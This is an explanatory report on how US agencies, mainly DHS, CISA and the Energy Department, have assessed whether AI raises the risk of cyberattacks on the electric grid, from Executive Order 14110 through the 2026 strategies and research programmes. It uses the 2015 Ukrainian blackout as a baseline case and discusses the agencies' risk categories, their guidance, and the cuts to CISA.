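# US government assessments of whether AI raises the risk of cyberattacks on the power grid

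## The agencies, the 2023 order and what a risk assessment must contain

Since 2023 the United States government has been assessing how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the security of the country's infrastructure, including the electric grid. The main public documents come from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of Energy (DOE). Much of this work followed from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which told federal agencies to assess AI risks to each infrastructure sector every year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, days before the second annual assessments were due. The documents cover both the AI that utilities install and the AI that attackers might use against them. Whether AI makes a cyberattack on the grid more likely depends mostly on how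 attackers use it. There is no public figure for that likelihood, though agencies may hold classified estimates.

### From an office network to a blackout

A utility runs two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and personnel files. Operational technology (OT), which engineers often call industrial control systems, consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers and turbines. An intruder in the IT network can steal data or lock up the billing system without interrupting power, but one who controls the OT can cut off customers by opening a breaker, the heavy switch that connects a line to the rest of the grid. IT is easier to break into because office staff read outside email all day, so the risk to the power supply depends largely on whether an intruder can cross from IT to OT.

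Attackers made that crossing at three regional power distribution companies in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. The official US account is CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. A team from several bodies, including DOE and the FBI, travelled to Ukraine and interviewed staff at six organisations.

The companies had received phishing emails with malicious Microsoft Office attachments, which reportedly installed malware named BlackEnergy. The attackers also obtained genuine login credentials. The US team suspected that BlackEnergy had helped the attackers get these credentials but could not confirm it. The credentials let the attackers use the companies' own remote-access connections to reach the systems that control the breakers. Several people then operated the breakers remotely. The three companies were attacked within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers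 lost power. At the end, the attackers wiped some systems, corrupted the firmware of communication devices at substations and scheduled shutdowns of the servers' backup power. The team judged that they did this to hamper repairs.

The attackers began reconnaissance about six months before the blackout, according to *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, the law firm Hunton's summary of an industry analysis. The malware itself seems to have been replaceable, since CISA noted that any remote-access Trojan would have worked. But the attackers needed to know how these particular companies ran their substations.

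The official account is limited because the team could not independently review the technical evidence and relied on interviews and documents. In a 2021 update, the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors. AI plays no part in the account, so the case works as a baseline for considering at which stages an AI tool might have saved the attackers time.

CISA's advice to utilities focuses on the connection between the two networks. It advises owners to isolate control systems from untrusted networks, especially the internet, and to limit remote access. Where data only needs to flow outwards, it recommends a "data diode", a device that physically restricts traffic to one direction. It also advises owners to practise running or shutting down the equipment safely while the control system itself is counteracting their actions.

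### Who answers for the grid

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. DHS has overall responsibility and acts through CISA, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Congress created CISA in 2018. In April 2024, the president's National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) confirmed CISA's director as national coordinator for infrastructure security. Each sector also has a lead agency, which the law calls a sector risk management agency. DOE is the lead agency for the energy sector, which includes electricity, oil and natural gas.

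Within DOE, the Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) is responsible for this work. Its job includes exercises in which oil and gas companies test their emergency plans under pressure, according to a June 2026 item in the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Strengthening Grid Reliability and Security*. DHS leads the separate sectors for nuclear reactors and dams, so an assessment of the energy sector does not have to cover every plant that feeds the grid.

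None of these agencies runs the power system. Private companies own much of the country's infrastructure, and successive administrations have preferred a partnership model in which the owners are ultimately responsible for assessing and reducing the risk to their own assets. But if a cyber intrusion or physical attack leads to a declared grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order operators to take specified measures.

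Private ownership also limits what the government knows. Officials at the lead agencies have complained that it is hard to see a sector's weaknesses and assess them well because companies take part only voluntarily and the agencies have few staff or funds for the task. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework that had let companies and agencies discuss such weaknesses in confidence. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports from early 2026 that a replacement was close to ready.

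### What the 2023 order asked for

Section 4.3 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the lead agencies and relevant regulators to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of AI risks for their sectors within 90 days "and at least annually thereafter". They had to coordinate with CISA, which would look at cross-sector risks. The order only encouraged independent regulatory agencies to contribute.

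The order told the agencies to assess the risks that could come from "the use of AI" in their sectors, including any way that "deploying AI" might leave infrastructure more exposed to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. They also had to consider how to reduce those vulnerabilities. On a plain reading, this wording is about AI that the sector itself uses.

If a utility installs an AI tool to forecast demand and lets the forecasts influence which generators run, Section 4.3 clearly covers the risk that the tool fails or that somebody feeds it false data. A utility with no AI would have no such risk to report, but an intruder could still use a language model to write better phishing emails or find flaws in the utility's remote-access software. That danger depends on what attackers can do and whom they choose to attack, and hardly at all on what the utility buys. The word "including"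 left agencies free to consider such attackers, but the order did not require it.

Other parts of the order were more relevant to attackers' use of AI because they dealt with testing the models themselves. Section 4.1 gave DOE 270 days to develop a plan for tools and test facilities to evaluate AI models. The tools had to check, among other things, whether a model could produce outputs that threatened critical infrastructure or energy security. Section 4.2 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, including whether a model could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. Both provisions could yield evidence about what a model can do, but neither required an estimate of how likely an attack on a given sector was.

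Section 4.3 also gave DHS 180 days to add AI guidance to safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners. The White House was then to coordinate steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. The section also called for a new board of AI experts to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security.

### CISA's three categories

In December 2023 CISA gave the lead agencies a template for their assessments and a guide that sorted AI risks into three categories. The guide's definitions appear in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

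- **Attacks using AI** are physical or cyber attacks on infrastructure that somebody plans, automates, enhances or scales up with AI. CISA's example is social engineering: tricking people into revealing sensitive information or doing something that compromises security.
- **Attacks targeting AI systems** aim at AI that supports the infrastructure, for instance by manipulating it into harmful behaviour.
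- **Failures in AI design and implementation** need no attacker. Poor planning or execution makes the AI malfunction or behave in unintended ways, and the infrastructure suffers.

The first category goes beyond the plain wording of section 4.3, and it is the one that bears on whether AI makes a grid attack more likely. CISA's example matches the first step in Ukraine, the phishing email, but the category would also include AI that helped an intruder study a control system or coordinate strikes on several companies at once. A statement that "AI raises the risk" to the grid can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which category it refers to.

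### Threat, vulnerability, likelihood, impact

Naming a danger is only the start of a risk assessment. Drawing on federal guidance, GAO lists four factors that an assessment should document:

- A **threat** is a circumstance or event that could do harm, such as a hostile state's hackers trying to black out a region.
- A **vulnerability** is a weakness that the threat can exploit, such as a remote-access account with only a password to protect it.
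- **Likelihood** is the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability.
- **Impact** is the magnitude of the harm to be expected.

The **level of risk** combines how probable an event is with how bad its consequences would be, so it cannot be determined without both.

GAO does not prescribe a formula. The simplest one multiplies probability by harm:

$$R = p \times H$$

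Suppose, with an invented probability, that an attack on the Ukrainian scale has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. Then $R = 0.01 \times 225{,}000$, or 2,250 customers losing power per year on average. If AI tools doubled the chance and left the damage unchanged, the figure would rise to 4,500. AI's contribution would be the difference:

$$\Delta R = (p_{\text{with AI}} - p_{\text{without AI}}) \times H$$

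Measuring how much AI adds to the risk therefore requires a baseline as well as a forecast. AI might also make attacks more damaging, which would change $H$. If nobody can defend a percentage, an assessor can use rankings such as low, medium and high, but these still require a judgement on both parts.

GAO defines likelihood by what a threat is capable of, but defines the level of risk by the probability that an event occurs. For deliberate attacks, the two can differ greatly. The same audit cites a February 2024 advisory in which US agencies and their foreign partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were seeking access to American infrastructure that they could use in a major crisis or conflict. The chance that such hackers could cause a blackout may be high, but the chance that they will in a given year depends largely on whether such a crisis or conflict occurs, which has little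 to do with AI.

Impact is also hard to assess because it depends on whose losses the assessor counts. The 2015 outages in Ukraine lasted several hours and affected a very small share of the country's consumers. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which shares threat information within the power industry, rated their impact on the power system as a whole as low. It added that the affected companies probably rated the same events as high or critical.

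### From the order to its revocation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November–December 2023 | CISA publishes an AI roadmap, holds a workshop for the lead agencies and sends them its categories and template |
| 29 January 2024 | Deadline for the first assessments; nine agencies submit 17, covering the 16 sectors and, separately, elections |
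| April 2024 | DHS publishes guidelines for infrastructure owners, CESER reports on AI and energy, and President Biden issues NSM-22 |
| August 2024 | CISA issues a revised template |
| 18 December 2024 | GAO publishes its audit of the assessments |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| End of January 2025 | The second round of assessments would have fallen due |

The revocation ended the order's requirement for yearly risk assessments. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists Biden's AI order among dozens of revoked actions and makes no exception for section 4.3. A month earlier, DHS had told GAO that its new template would help the agencies finish the second round on time. GAO's status note on its audit does not indicate whether any agency filed.

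Existing documents did not lapse when the order was revoked. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Guidelines that did not conflict with the policy could stay. DHS closed the advisory board in March 2025, along with a number of other advisory bodies.

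The defence authorisation act for 2021 still requires each lead agency to assess the risks to its sector, because a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. DOE must still assess risks to energy, and it may include AI, but Executive Order 14110 no longer requires it to produce a separate AI assessment each year.

NSM-22 offered another way to get such assessments, but work under it has also stalled. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* refers to guidance that the agency had already given the lead agencies on writing sector risk assessments. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS told GAO that it had paused work under the memorandum as a result. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish improving its guidance on AI risk assessments by 31 March 2027, more than two years after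 the order requiring the assessments was revoked.

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy*, published in June 2026, does not restore the yearly AI assessments. It calls for "revising risk assessment requirements" and for a National Risk Register, and it says the government should quantify risk using realistic assessments instead of speculative scenarios. It mentions AI mainly as something to build and use.

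Federal attention to attackers' use of AI has moved towards the models themselves. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, which TechTarget describes as voluntary on its face. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the order centres on a review of powerful models before release, in which the government would request up to 30 days of early access. Selected infrastructure operators would also get early access so that they can prepare for what the models can do.

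## What DHS and CISA have said about attackers using AI

### The 2023 roadmap

CISA (2023) published its first plan for AI, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, within weeks of Executive Order 14110. The roadmap grouped the agency's planned work for 2023 and 2024 into five "lines of effort": using AI in its own operations, helping others adopt AI securely, protecting critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI, working with other agencies and foreign partners on AI policy, and hiring and training staff with AI expertise.

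The third line of effort, on malicious use, had three objectives. The first was regular contact with companies that develop AI tools. An AI working group of the IT industry's sector council would keep advising CISA, and CISA would start a new group, JCDC.AI, inside the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its existing forum for planning cyber defence with companies. JCDC.AI might bring AI providers and infrastructure operators together to plan for specific risks. The second objective was to share information about "AI-driven threats" through JCDC.AI and other partnerships. The third was to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure, which meant publishing material on emerging risks and deciding which analytical framework to use.

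In November 2023 CISA had not yet settled on a method, and the roadmap contains no estimate of the threat. The closest it comes is a passing remark that adversaries are adopting AI and that AI "expands the cyber threat landscape". CISA cited no incident or data for this and did not compare attacks that use AI with attacks that don't. These omissions are normal in a plan of work, but they mean the roadmap is not evidence that the danger to the grid has grown.

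Much of the work CISA planned under the heading of malicious use was about protecting AI systems. CISA wanted JCDC.AI to deal with threats and vulnerabilities "affecting AI systems". It also planned tabletop exercises on "AI-enhanced attacks", in which participants talk through their response to an invented incident, but the outcome it hoped for was AI systems safe from manipulation or abuse. CISA copied the order's instruction to assess AI risks into the roadmap's second line of effort, on secure adoption, which fits the plain reading of section 4.3.

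CISA proposed to measure progress on the third line by counting the publications and engagements that spread awareness of AI risks and better ways to manage them. That count can rise without any utility becoming harder to attack. CISA called its measures "notional", wrote that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find, and promised more specific ones in its annual operating plans.

CISA has since marked the roadmap as archived, but it did a good part of what it had promised. The planned guide to AI risks for infrastructure owners appeared in April 2024. According to GAO, CISA also helped the lead agencies with their assessments through three workshops and a revised template, though the template still had gaps. CISA also set up JCDC.AI, which ran two tabletop exercises in 2024, the first about an incident involving an AI system. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing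 information about such incidents.

CISA had also planned to bring AI into Secure by Design, its campaign to get technology companies to build security into their products. The campaign's leaders left at the start of the second Trump administration, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported a year later that CISA had taken no public action on the campaign since.

### The April 2024 guidelines

DHS released its safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners on 29 April 2024, as the executive order required. CISA led the work and based the guidelines on its analysis of the assessments that the lead agencies had submitted in January 2024, so the guidelines are the closest thing to a public summary of those assessments.

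The agencies reported mostly on beneficial uses of AI. They identified more than 150, which CISA sorted into ten categories: operational awareness, performance optimisation, automation of operations, event detection, forecasting, research and development, systems planning, customer service automation, modelling and simulation, and physical security. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the most common uses involved predictive AI. Adoption was lower where the output is more uncertain or the logic more complex, as in forecasting and simulation, and the sectors mainly used AI for work that was already partly automated. Adoption was rising, according to most assessments.

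According to GAO, the agencies "consistently viewed AI as a potential means for adversaries to expand and enhance" their current cyber tactics, techniques and procedures. This is a judgement about what AI could do, and it does not imply that any agency had seen such an attack in its sector. The phrase "expand and enhance" suggests more attacks of the same kinds, and better ones. On that view, a utility should expect more convincing phishing emails or faster searches for weak remote-access accounts before a wholly new way of opening a breaker.

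The agreement among the agencies is weaker evidence than it looks. The month before the deadline, CISA sent them all its guide to AI risks, whose definition of attacks using AI already included enhancing and scaling attacks. GAO mentions that guide as an example of the sources the assessments cited, and literature reviews and talks with industry as examples of their methods. If the 17 assessments started from the same definition, it isn't surprising that they agree with it. They may well be right, but their agreement reflects a shared expectation and doesn't amount to 17 separate observations.

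The guidelines give examples of what attackers might do. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists physical attacks by autonomous systems, AI-enabled supply chain compromises, autonomous malware, social engineering and intellectual property theft. It does not rank them by likelihood or harm. At a power company, social engineering would help an intruder get into the office network. Malware that could find its own way from there into the control system would be far more serious, because it would replace some of the skilled people who did that work by hand.

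DHS organised its advice under four headings from a voluntary framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body:

- **Govern:** make someone responsible for AI risk and build a culture that takes it seriously.
- **Map:** understand where the organisation uses AI and what could go wrong in that setting.
- **Measure:** find repeatable ways to test and track the risks.
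- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most and put controls on them.

A utility could apply all of this to a program that predicts equipment faults by naming an owner for it, noting which decisions depend on its output, tracking how often it is wrong and having staff check its warnings. These steps would do little against an intruder using a language model abroad. The guidelines also pass on the agencies' own suggestions. Some of these protect the operator's own AI, such as checking datasets and models, having people monitor automated processes and setting rules for AI use. The others, which could help against attackers who use AI, are ordinary security practices such as planning the response to an incident, managing supply-chain risk and training staff. They may be good advice, since an AI-written phishing email still has to fool a person and an intruder still has to get from IT to OT.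 But a utility that already followed these practices would have learned little from the guidelines about how much more of them it needed.

The guidelines apply to all 16 sectors, and DHS expected individual sectors to write more tailored advice where needed. Nothing in the accounts of the guidelines by GAO, Industrial Cyber, Hogan Lovells or the trade press is specific to electricity.

Outside experts welcomed the document. In SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA's new AI guidelines*, Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni called the strategic recommendations useful but asked for guidance that operators could put into practice, such as reference architectures and configuration checklists. In November 2024, DHS released a framework on roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure, which officials told GAO would contain specific recommended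 practices for owners and operators.

### Guidance on AI inside control systems

The more technical advice came in December 2025, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in OT*. CISA and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from five other countries also took part. The paper covers the AI that operators put into their own control systems, so like much of the earlier work, it treats attackers mainly as people who might tamper with that AI or steal its data.

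The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Under the last, the agencies want humans to stay involved in critical decisions and the system to fall back on conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

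Electricity gets a little more attention here than in the 2024 guidelines. The agencies work through an invented case in which an operator wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The risk they name is that the operator replaces equipment too early. They also mention that vendors now build AI into devices, for example models that predict how grid frequency will behave. (Frequency has to stay close to a fixed value, and it drifts when generation and demand do not match.)

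One of the two warnings that bear directly on an attack is that AI can open new paths into the control system, especially if it needs a connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud. The agencies therefore prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving anything outside lasting access to it. The data diode in CISA's advice after the Ukrainian blackout follows the same idea.

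The agencies also warn that an operator may gather sensor readings in one place to train a model, and that an attacker could use this collection to plan a more precisely targeted physical effect. They describe network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams as highly valuable to adversaries. Whether or not they used AI, anyone who stole a well-organised archive of how a utility runs its equipment could skip some of the long reconnaissance that the attackers in Ukraine needed.

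### A smaller agency and more capable models

CISA was shrinking when this guidance appeared. It had lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, published in May 2026. President Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million and up to 766 more full-time posts. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not replaced her.

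The timing mattered because officials expected AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos to make cyberattacks much more powerful. Anthropic at first gave only certain groups access to Mythos, including some federal agencies but not CISA. Two people familiar with the matter told Axios that CISA had a secondary role in the government's response, and an industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA would normally help policymakers understand how the threat was changing but lacked the "bench strength" to do so.

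The figures on staff and budget are fairly reliable. The claims about lost influence come largely from unnamed sources and from officials of earlier administrations, some of whom once ran CISA or its predecessor. Axios also notes that some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts.

The administration says the cuts return CISA to its core mission of protection. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, told Cybersecurity Dive around the start of 2026 that the agency had "sharpened its mission" and would continue to work "shoulder-to-shoulder" with its partners. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing centre, disagreed, arguing that protecting infrastructure depends on the outside relationships that the cuts had damaged. By May, the agency appeared to be partly reversing the cuts. Nick Andersen, by then the acting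 director, told staff that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. The agency did not respond to Axios' requests for comment.

Some of the losses affect what the government can learn about attacks, and so whether anyone could estimate how likely they are. The vast majority of cyberattacks in the United States go unreported. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report incidents to CISA, but the agency has not finished the detailed rule. It missed the October 2025 deadline and moved it to May 2026. Industry groups complain that the draft is too broad and burdensome, and some question whether CISA could make use of all the reports. Without something like this rule, it is hard to establish a baseline for how often intruders get into utilities now.

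### Gold Eagle

The administration's main practical response to AI hacking so far is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched on 14 July 2026. It grew out of the June executive order on AI and security. It is meant to use advanced models, including Mythos, to find software flaws and get them fixed before attackers exploit them.

Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws from government and industry, picks out the most serious and coordinates the repairs. CISA takes part alongside the White House and the departments of the Treasury and Defense. A draft of the June order had put the Treasury in charge of setting up the clearinghouse, with help from CISA, the NSA and the White House. Axios saw this as a step down for CISA, which had until then led efforts to identify and warn about exploitable flaws. At the launch the administration did not specify who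 would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle has no power to make companies fix flaws. Experts told Eric Geller of Cybersecurity Dive that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

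Earlier in 2026 the administration had contacted utilities when AI developers seemed about to release models that could both defend infrastructure and threaten it. Michael Coe, a vice president of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that AI was making many people nervous because some models had enabled attacks "in weeks and days, rather than months and years". This claim is more specific than anything in the 2024 guidelines because it concerns how long an attack takes. But it is one industry official's impression, and Coe was talking about attacks on systems in general. Nobody has shown a comparable speed-up for the whole sequence of steps that ends in a blackout.

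Coe said that patches and other defences now have to arrive just as fast. This is hard for a utility, which may have to wait for a planned outage before it can safely update the computers that control its equipment. The June order directs federal agencies to help local utilities get AI-enabled security tools, and DOE is paying for a programme in which Coe's association helps its members assess the security of their IT and OT.

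Gold Eagle also addresses only one way of getting in. The attackers in the Ukrainian case relied on phishing emails and genuine credentials, so faster patches would probably not have kept them out. On the day Gold Eagle launched, CISA and other agencies warned that Russian hackers were targeting vulnerable networking devices in energy and other sectors, a problem closer to what a clearinghouse could help with. S&P Global's report on that warning does not link the Russian activity to AI.

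### The October 2026 plan

CISA published its strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, on 26 October 2026. The ten-page document largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles, according to Starks (2026) in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*. The three words of the subtitle stand for leading national cyber defence, prioritising infrastructure security, and preparing the country to withstand attacks.

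CISA's new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, as Geller (2026) points out in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure*, writes that CISA promises to lead national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, "including superintelligence and quantum computing". "Superintelligence" probably just means AI here, because a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The promise is about securing the technology, whereas in 2023 CISA gave attackers' use of AI its own line of effort.

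The plan's proposals on OT are more useful to the grid. CISA wants to work with owners to modernise their control systems, keep better track of the equipment on them, detect unusual activity and check the integrity of their supply chains. These measures would help against an intruder whether or not AI was involved. The agency also wants to lead efforts to assess emerging technology for cybersecurity and deploy it quickly, according to Coker (2026), in *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy*.

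In the foreword, Andersen writes that there is "no guarantee that a strong defense will eliminate intrusions", so operators must be able to detect intruders quickly, evict them and keep essential services running. Andersen had gone further at a conference in June, according to the headline of Geller (2026), *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*. That prediction has no date, covers every sector and does not indicate how much AI contributes.

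Critics told Starks that the administration's cuts had left CISA understaffed, including in many of the areas the new strategy focuses on. CISA has given itself 60 days to begin reviewing whether its services and capabilities match the strategy, and 180 days to explain how it will carry out the strategy and measure the results. It has promised to report on progress after a year.

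## What the Energy Department has said about AI and attacks on energy systems

### The April 2024 summary

DOE published its first assessment of AI and the security of the energy sector on 29 April 2024, the same day that DHS released its guidelines. Executive Order 14110 had given DOE 90 days for the underlying work, which its cybersecurity office, CESER, did with DOE's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The public document summarises a longer assessment that CESER developed with partners in the energy industry.

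CESER described the summary as an initial survey. The Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), called the longer document an "interim assessment" and promised an updated one by the end of that year.

Most of the message was favourable to AI. CESER identified ten broad groups of uses for it in energy and judged that AI could improve nearly every aspect of the sector, security included, as long as utilities had regularly updated guidance on using it safely. It sorted the risks into four categories:

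- **Unintentional failure modes of AI:** the AI goes wrong without anybody attacking it, as when a demand forecast breaks down in weather unlike anything in its training data.
- **Adversarial attacks against AI:** somebody manipulates an AI system that the energy company uses.
- **Hostile applications of AI:** somebody uses AI of their own to attack energy infrastructure.
- **Compromise of the AI software supply chain:** somebody tampers with AI software before it reaches the company.

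CISA calls attacks that use AI "hostile applications." The other three categories concern AI that energy companies run, so a company can reduce those risks by choosing its AI carefully or not using any.

### Hostile applications of AI

CESER said that AI may make attacks easier to carry out, or make already skilled attackers more effective. It did not quantify either possibility.

The two claims have different consequences for a utility. If AI makes attacks easier, more people can attempt them, including criminals who previously couldn't understand a substation's control system. If it makes skilled attackers more effective, the number of serious opponents stays about the same, but each works faster or does more damage. The team that blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 was already skilled, so only the second claim matters for an opponent like that. A researcher would test the first claim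 by comparing novices with and without AI, and the second by timing experts.

CESER's list of hostile uses includes reconnaissance. According to S&P Global's account at the time, software that searches text for signs of weakness can reduce the time and staff an attacker needs to study a target. Language models could already read and summarise documents in bulk in 2024. They would help most with public material, such as planning documents or a supplier's description of the equipment it has installed. They would be less help in learning how particular companies run their substations, which the attackers in the 2015 Ukrainian case spent months doing.

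CESER also warned that attackers could combine AI with other technologies, such as drones, to physically attack energy infrastructure. Such an attack can cause a blackout without anyone breaking into a computer network, so the usual advice to separate IT from OT would not stop it.

In the summary, CESER also wrote that AI is risky if "deployed naïvely", but that human supervision, protection of important models and datasets, and other good practices can mitigate the risks. Like much of the DHS advice, these measures protect a utility's own AI and do nothing about a model that an attacker runs. CESER's claim that most of the risk is manageable therefore doesn't cover attackers' use of AI. CESER separately acknowledged that hostile actors may find ways to use AI "regardless of whether AI technologies are deployed in service of energy infrastructure". Ordinary defences would still help against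 them.

### The promised update

CESER planned listening sessions with energy companies and technical experts for the summer of 2024, followed by the updated assessment. It also said it would work with the industry to examine which energy data is public and whether that data could weaken the security of the companies concerned, "including when potentially leveraged using AI-enabled tools". In that review, an analyst could have measured how much AI helps with reconnaissance by giving a language model only public documents and checking how much of a utility's layout it could reconstruct.

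Neither the update nor the data review seems to have been published. The update was due by the end of December 2024, weeks before President Trump revoked the order, so the change of administration doesn't fully explain this. CESER may have finished one or both and kept them internal. It would have good reason to withhold the data review, because publishing a list of the public documents most useful to attackers would help them. The April 2024 summary still appears to be DOE's latest public assessment of the subject.

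### AI-FORTS

Under the Trump administration, CESER has focused on a research programme called Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems (AI-FORTS). It first proposed the programme to Congress in the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, with the goals of securing the energy sector "for AI", "with AI" and "from AI". "For AI" probably refers to the power supply that AI data centres need, which the same document discusses.

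That goal has since changed. The programme's current pillars appear in the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*:

- **Secure From AI** covers defending energy infrastructure against attacks that use AI, and developing the tests needed to anticipate them.
- **Secure With AI** covers using AI for defence, for example to detect intruders, support decisions during an incident or keep equipment running while an intruder is still in the network.
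- **Secure AI** covers protecting the AI that companies use to operate, control or defend energy systems.

Attackers' use of AI therefore has its own pillar, whereas in 2024 it was one of four risk categories. CESER's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats the three aims. The office released the plan, its first to cover five years, on 18 March 2026 (Department of Energy, *CESER Prioritizes American Energy Dominance and Infrastructure Hardening in New Strategic Plan*, 2026). The plan's three goals are to develop security technologies, harden infrastructure, and respond to incidents (Department of Energy, 2026). AI-FORTS comes under the first goal, as does a programme for designing equipment so that its engineering limits what a cyberattack can do.

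The programme has no budget line of its own, so its funding is hard to tell. In the 2026 request it shared $21.5 million with other research on cybersecurity tools. For 2027, the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts it in a $27 million line called Technology Development, which also pays for work on wildfires, winter storms, substation shootings and electromagnetic pulses. Spending on Secure From AI alone could be a small part of that.

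CESER, the programme's parent office, asked for $160.2 million for 2027, 16 per cent less than the $190 million Congress provided for 2026. Under the request, Livermore's funding for all its CESER work would rise from $22.8 million to $26.1 million, while the other national laboratories would receive less.

CESER also told Congress that it was moving from "more traditional cybersecurity R&D" to research on AI and on keeping systems running during an intrusion. The 2026 request would have ended $15.5 million a year for university research and cybersecurity centres. It would also have cut supply-chain work, including the programme that tests grid equipment for hidden flaws, from $29 million to $20 million. The shift involves a trade-off, because finding and fixing a flaw in a common controller protects utilities from every attacker, with or without AI, as does research on keeping systems running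 during an intrusion.

Much of the AI-FORTS work CESER has announced so far is about using AI for defense. Three of the four projects described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* (August 2026) aim to detect, explain or respond to attacks on the grid. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes a related tool that uses language models to help utility operators detect cyber threats and locate their source.

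Sandia's fourth project, STAISYS, comes closer to measuring risk. The team will build emulated energy systems with AI in them, simulate attacks, and use statistics to estimate the effects of different kinds of attack and the uncertainty in those estimates. But the project studies AI that is part of the infrastructure, so the results will mainly describe attacks on that AI.

The most direct plan to rate the danger from attackers who use AI is in CESER's threat analysis budget, not in AI-FORTS. For 2027, CESER wants to complete a National Energy Sector Risk Register that will "catalog and grade" all kinds of threats, including "AI-enabled adversaries". A grade would be more than DOE has published so far, but it would show how much AI adds to the danger only if CESER also graded the same attackers without AI. CESER has not told Congress how it will assign the grades or whether it will publish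 them.

### From "may" to "increasingly"

DOE now describes attackers' use of AI as a growing practice rather than a possibility. In 2024, CESER wrote that hostile actors "may find ways" to use AI. On its AI-FORTS page, DOE now states that malicious actors "are increasingly leveraging" language models and other AI tools to exploit cyber vulnerabilities, "including in critical infrastructure".

The page cites no incident, count or source for the change. CESER's director, Alex Fitzsimmons, used similar language at a conference in March 2026. Smalley reported in *Energy Department's CESER office to release strategic plan* that he spoke of defending against adversaries who deploy "AI-enabled offensive cyber weapons". Smalley's report contains no example either. Both statements also explain why CESER is investing in AI, which is a reason to want the evidence behind them.

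The claim could easily be true. AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, and CESER has sources that the public doesn't. At its Energy Threat Analysis Center, government and industry analysts work together on classified and unclassified information, and another programme places sensors on energy companies' IT networks. But the sensors record traffic such as login attempts and scans, which will often look the same whether a person or a language model wrote the script. Evidence of AI use is more likely to come from the companies that run the models, or from tools and messages that investigators recover after an attack.

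DOE's own experience offers some indirect evidence that AI could help attackers. Officials said in November 2026 that AI was helping to find vulnerabilities in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). An attacker could use AI for the same purposes, although DOE and its laboratories can use grid data that most attackers would first have to steal.

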